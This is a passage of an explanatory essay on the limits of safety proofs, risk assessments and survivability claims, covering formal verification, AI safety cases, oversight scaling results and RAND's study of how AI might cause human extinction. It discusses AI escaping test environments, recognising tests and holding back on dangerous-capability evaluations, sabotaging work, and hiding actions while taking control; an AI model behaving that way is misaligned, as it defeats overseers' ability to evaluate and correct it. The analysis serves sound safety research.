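The proof covers every possible sequence of flows within the limit, over unlimited time, but it doesn't show that real flows stay within that limit. If a storm adds 1.2 cm every minute, a tank that starts exactly at its target rises to 1.2 cm above the target, then 1.8 cm, and overflows in the third minute. The proof is still valid, but its model doesn't fit the weather. The specification may also be wrong. If a blocked drain also causes flooding, proving that the water stays below the rim doesn't show that the floor stays dry.

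In the certificate's terms, b is zero under S. Someone who gives S a 99.9% probability can claim only that the overall risk of overflow is at most one in 1,000. This follows from the formula for argument failure, and the entire one in 1,000 comes from the chance that the assumptions are false.

Experience with proved software supports this view. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems (programs that run across several computers) that their developers had formally verified. They found 16 bugs, which were in the specifications, the verification tools, and the places where verified code met the unverified software around it. They found none in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. Three research systems are too few to give a failure rate for proofs, but the result suggests that a proof removes most errors in the part of a system it covers, and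 that testers should then concentrate on the specifications, tools and interfaces it depends on.

### Rice's theorem

People sometimes cite Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, to argue that nobody can prove advanced software safe. The theorem concerns properties of a program's behavior rather than its code. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly decide in finite time, for every program, whether it has the property.

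No universal checker can decide whether a program will ever send a launch command. If one existed, it could also decide whether any program P that contains no launch command finishes or runs forever. We could write a new program that runs P and then sends the command, and apply the checker to it. The new program sends the command if and only if P finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide for all programs whether they finish.

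The theorem rules out a single checker that works for all programs, but safety doesn't require one. Engineers only need to prove things about the program they intend to use, and they can choose one that makes the proof easy, such as the tank controller. They can also use a checker that sometimes returns "don't know" and treat that result as a rejection. This rejects some safe programs but never approves an unsafe one, provided that the checker itself is correct.

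Rice's theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so checking its behaviour is possible in principle. In practice, there can be too many cases to check. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (units of text) can receive 10<sup>500</sup> different prompts of 100 tokens. The columns of an addition let a proof cover every case in eight steps, but large neural networks have no known structure that would allow a similar shortcut.

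### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and others propose using such proofs for AI. Their approach has three parts. A world model describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification says which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a proven upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. In the tank example, the equation x/2 + d with its limit on d is the world model, staying below the rim is the specification, and the short argument about numbers between −2 and 2 is the proof the verifier must produce.

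The proposal doesn't require anyone to fully understand the AI's inner workings. The proof may apply to a simpler controller that checks each action and blocks any that it can't show to be safe. The AI may even write the proof itself, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, and a small, trusted program can check it. The world model can also be conservative. If engineers don't know how strong storms get, they can allow for stronger ones than anyone has seen, though this requires a larger tank.

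In a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification, Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to symbols, while the threats that matter most are physical. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require a model of how it acts in the human body, and biologists have nothing close to a complete one. The verifier would also need accurate measurements of the system's surroundings, and people would have to keep inspecting the hardware to make sure it still matched the description in the proof.

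This objection is strong against a guarantee that an AI will cause no serious harm of any kind. Such a guarantee would need a world model that includes biology, politics and human psychology, and the chance of an important error in that model would probably be far larger than any failure probability the verifier could prove. The objection is weaker for narrow uses. Engineers have good models of electrical circuits and power grids, so a certificate could be useful for an AI that may act on such a system only through a verified controller. But that certificate would not apply to an AI that can persuade the operators to switch the controller off.

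### Risk assessments and safety cases for AI

Developers can't yet prove much about large AI models, so they use weaker kinds of evidence. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) borrows a method from nuclear power and aerospace. Assessors list features of an AI system, such as its abilities, its knowledge and the tools it can use, and trace how each might lead to harm in society. They estimate the likelihood and severity of each path and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook then combines the estimates into a report card.

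The method gives numbers in broad bands, typically a factor of ten wide, because the harms are new and there are few records to count. Bands reflect this uncertainty better than precise figures would, but they widen quickly when assessors multiply them. Suppose a path to disaster has five steps, and the assessors can say only that each has a probability between 1% and 10%. The probability of the whole path is then between one in ten billion and one in 100,000.

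The numbers also depend on the assumption that the assessors have found the important paths. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that no current method fully guarantees safety. They point out that engineers can calculate the failure rate of a power grid from those of its generators and cables, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. An AI system may also start to fail in new ways while people are using it. Recording the assumptions lets other people challenge them, though they may still be false.

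A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four arguments that a safety case for AI might use. The system may be unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls may prevent one, the system may be trustworthy despite being able to cause one, or people may rely on the judgement of other AI systems that they have good reason to trust. The developer's main assumption changes with the argument. A developer who claims inability assumes that testers have brought out everything the system can do, while one who claims control assumes that the system can't find a gap in the safeguards.

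A safety case doesn't have to include a probability, and preparing the case doesn't guarantee careful thought. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed the main dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying must be safe anyway.

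OpenAI's statement of September 2026 concerned safety cases for training, which takes place before a model reaches any user. Unlike a certificate for release, a certificate for training covers the training run itself, including any tools the model can operate during it. Its main assumption is that the model can't get out of its test environment. Developers also have to make the safety case before the finished model exists. They can test earlier and smaller models, but they have to assume that the new one won't acquire a dangerous ability before the next check.

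### Verbal ratings and the Compton constant

In a February 2026 report, Anthropic described the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work as "very low but not negligible". In a later report, it rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models. The comparison shows which way the risk moved, but without a number, readers can't tell whether "very low" means one in 100 or one in a million, or how far the risk could rise and still count as very low.

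The FAA avoids this problem by defining each of its verbal terms both in words and as a range of probabilities. An "extremely remote" failure, for example, is one that may happen a few times in the life of all aircraft of a type, with a probability between about one in a billion and one in ten million per flight hour. Anthropic could attach similar ranges to its ratings. The ranges would be judgements, as the ratings already are, but they would let outsiders check whether the company uses its terms consistently.

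In 2025, Tegmark proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people lose control of a very powerful AI. The name refers to the limit Arthur Compton supposedly set on the probability of catastrophe for the first atomic test. Tegmark's own estimate of the constant was above 90%.

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Tegmark and three colleagues studied how well a weaker AI can supervise a stronger one. They treated supervision as a contest and measured each side's skill with Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9%. They had language models play four games that represented supervision, fitted curves to the results, and calculated the best success rate for a chain of supervisors facing an AI 400 points stronger. The rate was about 52% in a debating game, 14% in the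 party game Mafia, 10% in a search for hidden flaws in code, and 9% in a war game.

These results imply a risk above 90% only if the real contest resembles the war game more than the debate, the stronger AI is trying to win, its developers rely on this kind of supervision alone, and a failure of supervision means a permanent loss of control. Someone who gives a 50% chance that all four assumptions hold, and puts the risk at 20% if they don't, gets 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 55%. The calculation is useful because it shows which assumptions matter, so a company that disagrees with Tegmark can say which one it rejects.

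### Why failures prove more than successes

The claim that a language model never gives harmful answers covers every answer it could give, so one harmful answer refutes it, but a thousand harmless ones don't establish it. At best, a thousand harmless answers show with 95% confidence that the rate of harmful answers is below about 0.3%.

Most certificates allow a few failures, so one failure doesn't strictly contradict them. But it can still be overwhelming evidence against them, as it can be against a forecast of one in a million. Faulty test equipment would usually be a better explanation than extreme bad luck, so testers should check the equipment first. If the equipment works, they should reject the certificate.

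Butler and Finelli find the same asymmetry in research on software. Experiments refuted the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, but no feasible experiment could confirm it for a target failure probability of one in a billion. A model of software failure that works well at moderate reliability might also be wrong at very high reliability, and no experiment could reveal this.

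If the independent team finds many faults in a reactor's software, the ONR treats them both as faults to repair and as evidence against the process that produced the software. Fixing them doesn't remove that evidence, because the same process may have left other faults that the team didn't find.

For AI, the asymmetry is greatest when testers look for dangerous abilities. If a model breaks into a well-defended computer during a test, it has the ability to do so. If it doesn't, it may lack the ability, the testers may have given it poor instructions, or it may have recognised the test and held back. A pass is weaker evidence of safety the more likely a dangerous model is to pass too. If a dangerous model could recognise every test and behave well, it would pass any number of such tests as surely as a safe one, so the results would not change the odds that the tested model is safe.

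## Whether a hazard can be shown to be survivable

A safety certificate limits the probability that something goes wrong. People may also accept a hazard because they expect humanity to survive it. If H is the hazard and X is human extinction as a result of it, then

P(X) = P(H) × P(X given H).

*Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods*, a study of leaves as emergency food, cites two models that put the probability of full-scale nuclear war at about 1% a year. If one such war in 1,000 would kill everyone, the risk of extinction from nuclear war is one in 100,000 a year. The probability of war depends on leaders, treaties and warning systems, while the probability that a war would kill everyone depends on fires, climate and food. A proof that this second probability is zero would be very valuable, because it would rule out extinction from nuclear war no matter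 how likely war is.

A higher chance of surviving a disaster doesn't always mean a lower risk of extinction. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a mild disaster, which would have a 1% chance of killing everyone, and a separate 1% chance of a severe one, which would have a 50% chance of killing everyone. The total risk of extinction is 0.6%, and the chance of surviving a disaster that happens is about 95%. A policy that prevents every mild disaster cuts the total risk to 0.5%, but the chance of surviving a disaster falls to 50% because only severe ones are left. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) therefore recommends comparing total risks when judging a policy.

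### What "fully survivable" means

Nuclear war could take many forms, which differ in the number of warheads, the targets, the season and what people do afterwards. Calling a hazard fully survivable means claiming that every form it could take would leave survivors.

Saying that a hazard is fully survivable is a stronger claim than saying that survival is highly probable. If 99 of 100 equally likely variants leave billions of people alive and one kills everybody, the probability of survival is 99%, but the hazard isn't fully survivable. Even a survival probability of one isn't enough, because a fatal variant could have probability zero and still be possible, like a dart hitting the exact midpoint of a target.

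Whether a hazard can be shown to be survivable also depends on how broadly people define it. "Nuclear war with today's arsenals" leaves out the larger arsenals that states might build later. Narrowing the definition makes survivability easier to prove, but the proof then covers fewer of the dangers people worry about.

"Survivable" can also refer to different outcomes. Sienicki and Sienicki separate three that a survivable hazard might have to avoid:

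- Extinction means that no human is left alive.
- Irreversible collapse means that people have permanently lost the capacity to maintain or rebuild a viable civilisation, though some may still be alive. Rebuilding need not restore today's institutions.
- Permanent disempowerment means that people have lost all meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and any realistic way to regain it. They could still be numerous and prosperous.

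A disaster that leaves 10,000 farmers alive avoids the first outcome but perhaps not the second. Avoiding all three is harder than avoiding any one, but the separate probabilities don't determine how much harder. If people have a 90% chance of avoiding each outcome, their chance of avoiding all three could be anywhere from 70% to 90%. It would be about 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) if the outcomes were independent, but a disaster that destroys civilisation would probably also make extinction more likely.

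Some routes to these outcomes involve no disaster. People might hand over one decision after another to AI systems until they could no longer take them back. If C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused by AI and E is any of the three outcomes, then

P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C) + P(E and not C).

Suppose the catastrophe has a 10% probability and leads to one of the outcomes 5% of the time, and gradual disempowerment without a catastrophe has a 2% probability. The total probability of these outcomes is 0.5% + 2% = 2.5%. Proof that the catastrophe never leads to one of them would reduce the total only to 2%.

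Sienicki and Sienicki call the catastrophe term "an accounting identity, not a risk estimate" and give no values for any of these probabilities. The equation follows from the rules of probability, so it is true whether AI is harmless or deadly. It helps catch omissions, such as a forecast that covers sudden disasters but ignores gradual ones.

### Limits and outcomes

Suppose 500 people are alive after a disaster, and an assessor gives them a 1% chance of lasting another century. As bad news arrives, she lowers this to 0.1%, then 0.01%. Her probability of extinction is approaching one, but 500 people are still alive. Extinction happens when the last person dies, whatever probability anyone gave it beforehand. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same distinction for their equation. If the probability of avoiding all three outcomes after a catastrophe tends to zero, the assessor is becoming more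 certain that at least one would follow, but nothing has yet happened. Total risk may also stay low, because if the catastrophe itself has a 1% probability, near-certain ruin afterwards adds only about 1%.

Failure to recover by some date doesn't prove that a loss is permanent. Rome had perhaps a million inhabitants under its first emperors, shrank to some tens of thousands in the Middle Ages, and did not reach a million again until the twentieth century. An observer in 1500 could have pointed to a thousand years without recovery, but would have been wrong to call the loss permanent.

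Waiting provides some evidence that a collapse is permanent. Suppose an assessor thinks a collapse is equally likely to be permanent or temporary, and that temporary ones have a constant chance of ending each year and last 300 years on average. After 100 years without recovery, her probability that the collapse is permanent is 58%. After 1,000 years it is 97%, and it never reaches 100%. These figures depend on her guess of 300 years. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend reporting only that there has been "no recovery by this date". A claim of permanence needs a reason why people could never rebuild, such as the loss of something they can't replace.

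Survival to a date doesn't prove lasting safety either. Woolly mammoths lived on Wrangel Island in the Arctic for about 6,000 years after rising seas cut them off, and then died out. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, warn that a human population large enough to recover from a catastrophe might still face a high risk of extinction, because it would be much more vulnerable to the next one (The Sociable, *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens*, 2025). Even a small yearly risk of dying out would add up over the centuries, so a claim that a hazard is survivable needs to specify the period it covers.

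### An asteroid of known size

An asteroid's energy on impact is half its mass times the square of its speed. Astronomers can estimate its mass from its size and composition and calculate its speed from its orbit. A rocky asteroid 100 metres across that arrives at 20 km a second carries about 75 megatons of energy, compared with about 50 megatons for the largest nuclear bomb tested. An object in orbit around the Sun can hit the Earth at no more than about 72 km a second, and at that speed the same asteroid would carry roughly 970 megatons. Asteroids of this size hit the Earth every ten thousand years or so, so humans have survived many of them. This limit on energy and the record of survival are together very strong evidence that no asteroid up to this size can cause human extinction.

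The case is much weaker for larger asteroids, because a limit on energy doesn't limit the harm. Boslough (2019), in *Uncertainty and Risk at the Catastrophe Threshold*, explains that nobody knows how large an asteroid must be to end agriculture or kill everyone. In their 1994 risk assessment, Chapman and Morrison estimated, with large uncertainty, that an asteroid would have to be about 1.5 km in diameter to cause a global catastrophe, meaning one that kills at least a quarter of the world's people. Boslough adds that there may be no single threshold. The same asteroid might start vast fires or release greenhouse gases if it landed in one place, but do little global harm if it fell into a deep ocean.

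He estimates that an asteroid 5 km across would release about ten million megatons and kill billions of people. By his figures, such impacts happen about once in 30 million years, and he says mass extinctions are rarer, so most of these impacts probably don't cause one. The figures from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also imply this, with about five such impacts for every mass extinction. Neither set of figures shows whether humans would survive, since a species can die out without a mass extinction or survive one.

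Boslough puts the current risk from a 10 km asteroid, the size that killed the dinosaurs, at zero because astronomers would already have found one on a collision course. This is a claim about whether an impact will happen, and people might well not survive one. He makes an exception for large comets from the outer solar system, which astronomers can't track so far ahead.

One of Boslough's thought experiments shows what such a zero assumes. A student can remove the only bullet from a revolver before someone fires it at his head. If he does, the calculated risk is zero, but he may have miscounted the bullets, or the experimenter may have tricked him. Boslough calls this epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, as opposed to aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance. The zero for 10 km asteroids likewise depends on astronomers having missed none in their survey.

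### Nuclear winter

After a large nuclear war, smoke from burning cities could rise into the stratosphere and block sunlight for years. To estimate how many people would survive, researchers have to link several models. They estimate how much soot the fires would produce, use a climate model to find the resulting changes in light, temperature and rain, and then work out how much food people could grow under those conditions.

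Lili Xia and colleagues did this in 2022 for six amounts of soot, four of which are in the table. The first three come from scenarios of war between India and Pakistan. The fourth comes from a separate scenario with attacks on the United States, Russia, China, Japan, Britain, France and Germany.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
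| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

With 150 million tonnes of soot, farmland would cool by almost 15 °C at its coldest, and crops would provide about 90% fewer calories three to four years after the war. The widely quoted estimate that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people comes from the last column.

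These totals count the people whom the remaining food could not support if international trade stopped, people ate all stored food in the first year, and half the grain now fed to animals went to humans. Each country is also assumed to give as many people as possible enough to live on and the rest nothing. With 47 million tonnes of soot, 2.5 billion people have no food under these assumptions, but Xia and colleagues also find that there could be enough for everyone if people ate all the animal feed, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally across the world.

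The worst case still leaves food for about 1.4 billion of the 6.7 billion people in the calculation. That is strong evidence against extinction from a war like this, but fewer people could survive than the calculation suggests. Xia and colleagues left out greenhouses, hardier crops and foods that need little sunlight, which could raise the number of survivors, as well as shortages of fuel and fertiliser, damage from ultraviolet light and radioactive contamination, which could lower it. They used one climate model, one crop model and one fishery model, and ran the climate model only once for each war that produced more than five million tonnes of soot.

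Scientists also dispute the amount of soot. *Extinction of the human species* reports a prediction by Reisner and colleagues that fires would produce less soot and spread it less widely, making the effects milder. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* lists the uncertain inputs, including the number of cities hit, the smoke they produce, the share of soot that reaches the upper atmosphere and how long the effects last. Moderate uncertainty about each input compounds. If the amount of burning material, the share that becomes soot and the share that rises high enough could each be half or double the best estimate, the amount of soot in the stratosphere could be anywhere from an eighth of the best estimate to eight times it.

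One way to handle such uncertainty is to assume the worst about an input instead of estimating it. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examines whether New Zealand could feed itself after a nuclear war. Its scenarios range from no nuclear winter to heavy soot, and in all of them New Zealand loses all its trade. If the country could grow enough food without trade, any trade that continued would only help. But farmers would also lose imported fuel and machine parts, so the calculation has to account for how much they can grow without them.

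None of these studies covers every kind of nuclear war. The largest war in the table uses 4,400 weapons, about a third of the world's stock, and the stock was more than five times as large in the 1980s. *Extinction of the human species* judges that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. The evidence supports that judgement but doesn't establish that every possible nuclear war is survivable.

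### RAND's search for a fatal scenario

In 2025 three RAND researchers tried to describe how AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat", because people are too numerous, adaptable and spread out. They then looked for counterexamples involving nuclear weapons, pathogens and changes to the climate. They didn't count the collapse of civilisation as a counterexample, and they asked whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

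They found no plausible way for nuclear weapons to cause human extinction. There are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland, and even explosions over the areas with the most fuel to burn would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. The asteroid comparison is weak evidence of safety, because people might not have survived that impact either. Proving that nuclear war is survivable would require showing that it is milder than something people would survive.

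The team could not decide whether pathogens were survivable. A disease would have to kill about 99.99994% of the world's people to leave fewer than 5,000 alive. Vermeer thinks a combination of engineered pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it infected, but some communities would isolate themselves, and AI would have to reach them or kill them some other way.

Even if AI sped up ordinary global warming, people could still live in some places. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. The team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. According to The Sociable, the team called this a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of their hypothesis, although they were unsure how AI would help cause it.

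If the calculation about gases is right, at least one variant of deliberate warming would kill everyone, so the hazard isn't fully survivable. Making that much gas secretly would be difficult, which is a reason to think the disaster unlikely, but that difficulty wouldn't help anyone survive once the gas was in the air.

The negative finding about nuclear weapons is less secure, because three people's failure to think of a fatal plan doesn't show that none exists. The team also recognised that looking at one method at a time could be misleading. For example, a less deadly pathogen could still lead to extinction if someone used nuclear weapons against the survivors.

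Vermeer says that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to aim at it, control the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and keep working after its human maintainers were gone. He thinks someone could create such an AI, perhaps unintentionally, but that none of the three scenarios could happen by accident. Sienicki and Sienicki hold that AI could contribute to existential catastrophe without any intention to cause harm. The two views are partly compatible, because Sienicki and Sienicki include the loss of human control in their definition of existential catastrophe, and RAND left it out.

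Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that an AI which had taken control of the world could have billions of years to finish off humanity, and could order some people to kill others. This is a good reply to the argument that isolated communities would be hard to reach, since hiding for a few years is much easier than hiding forever. However, it assumes that AI can take control, keep it and maintain its own machines, so estimating the probability of extinction would require separate evidence for those steps. Even so, surviving the initial takeover might not be enough, because people who had lost control might also lose the means to prevent extinction later.

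### Hazards that respond to defences

Engineers can test a shelter against a given blast and expect the result to apply to the next asteroid that causes a blast of that size, because asteroids don't respond to defences. But a human attacker, or an AI with harmful goals, can study the defences and choose a method they don't stop.

Suppose a hazard has 100 variants and a defence works against 99 of them. If the variant is random, people have a 99% chance of surviving. If an attacker always chooses the variant that the defence fails against, they have no chance. If the attacker chooses that variant half the time and otherwise picks at random, people have about a 50% chance. The defence is the same in each case, so its performance against random variants is weak evidence of how well it would work against an attacker.

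Closing the gap may not solve the problem, because the attacker may invent a variant that isn't among the 100 listed. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* summarises a RAND paper on this difficulty with disease. Defenders have to prepare for many of the more than 1,500 known human pathogens and countless possible engineered ones, while an attacker needs only one. Developing and distributing a vaccine also takes much longer and costs much more than making a dangerous pathogen. Natural diseases can evolve resistance to drugs, but only an attacker can plan around a whole system of defences.

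An intelligent attacker still can't launch more warheads than exist or release more gas than factories have made. Limits on materials and equipment therefore support a claim of survivability better than predictions of the attacker's plan do, provided the attacker can't make more. This condition is hard to meet for pathogens, because a small sample can multiply.

### Claims that evidence can support

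No hazard can be proved fully survivable, because certainty about the physical world always depends on assumptions, as it does with safety certificates. Nobody can prove, for example, that the next strain of the common cold won't kill everyone. A missing proof isn't evidence of danger, since the proof is missing for colds and engineered plagues alike. Someone who would ban a technology only because nobody has proved it survivable would have to ban almost everything.

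People can still ask for a more limited claim with its assumptions stated. For small asteroids, the claim is that no impact by an object up to 100 metres across can cause extinction, provided that astronomers have measured its size correctly and that it orbits the Sun. For nuclear winter, it is that a war which puts 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere would probably leave many people able to grow food two years later, provided the models are roughly right and farming continues in the less affected countries. The asteroid claim covers every impact in its class, while the nuclear winter claim covers only one amount of soot for a short period and doesn't cover whether civilisation would recover. For an AI that seeks human extinction, RAND's work supports a list of obstacles the AI would face, but not a minimum number of survivors.

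The more likely a hazard is, the stronger the claim that it is survivable has to be. If nuclear war has a 1% chance of happening each year, keeping the risk of extinction below one in a million a year requires the probability that a war would kill everyone to be below one in 10,000. Suppose the models predict survivors in every case, but an assessor thinks there is a 2% chance that they miss something important, and a 1% risk of extinction after a war if they do. Her probability of extinction after a war is then one in 5,000, which is twice the limit. Better models might lower it if she trusted them more. Halving the probability of war would also bring the yearly risk down to one in a million, without anyone having to predict how crops would grow in the dark.
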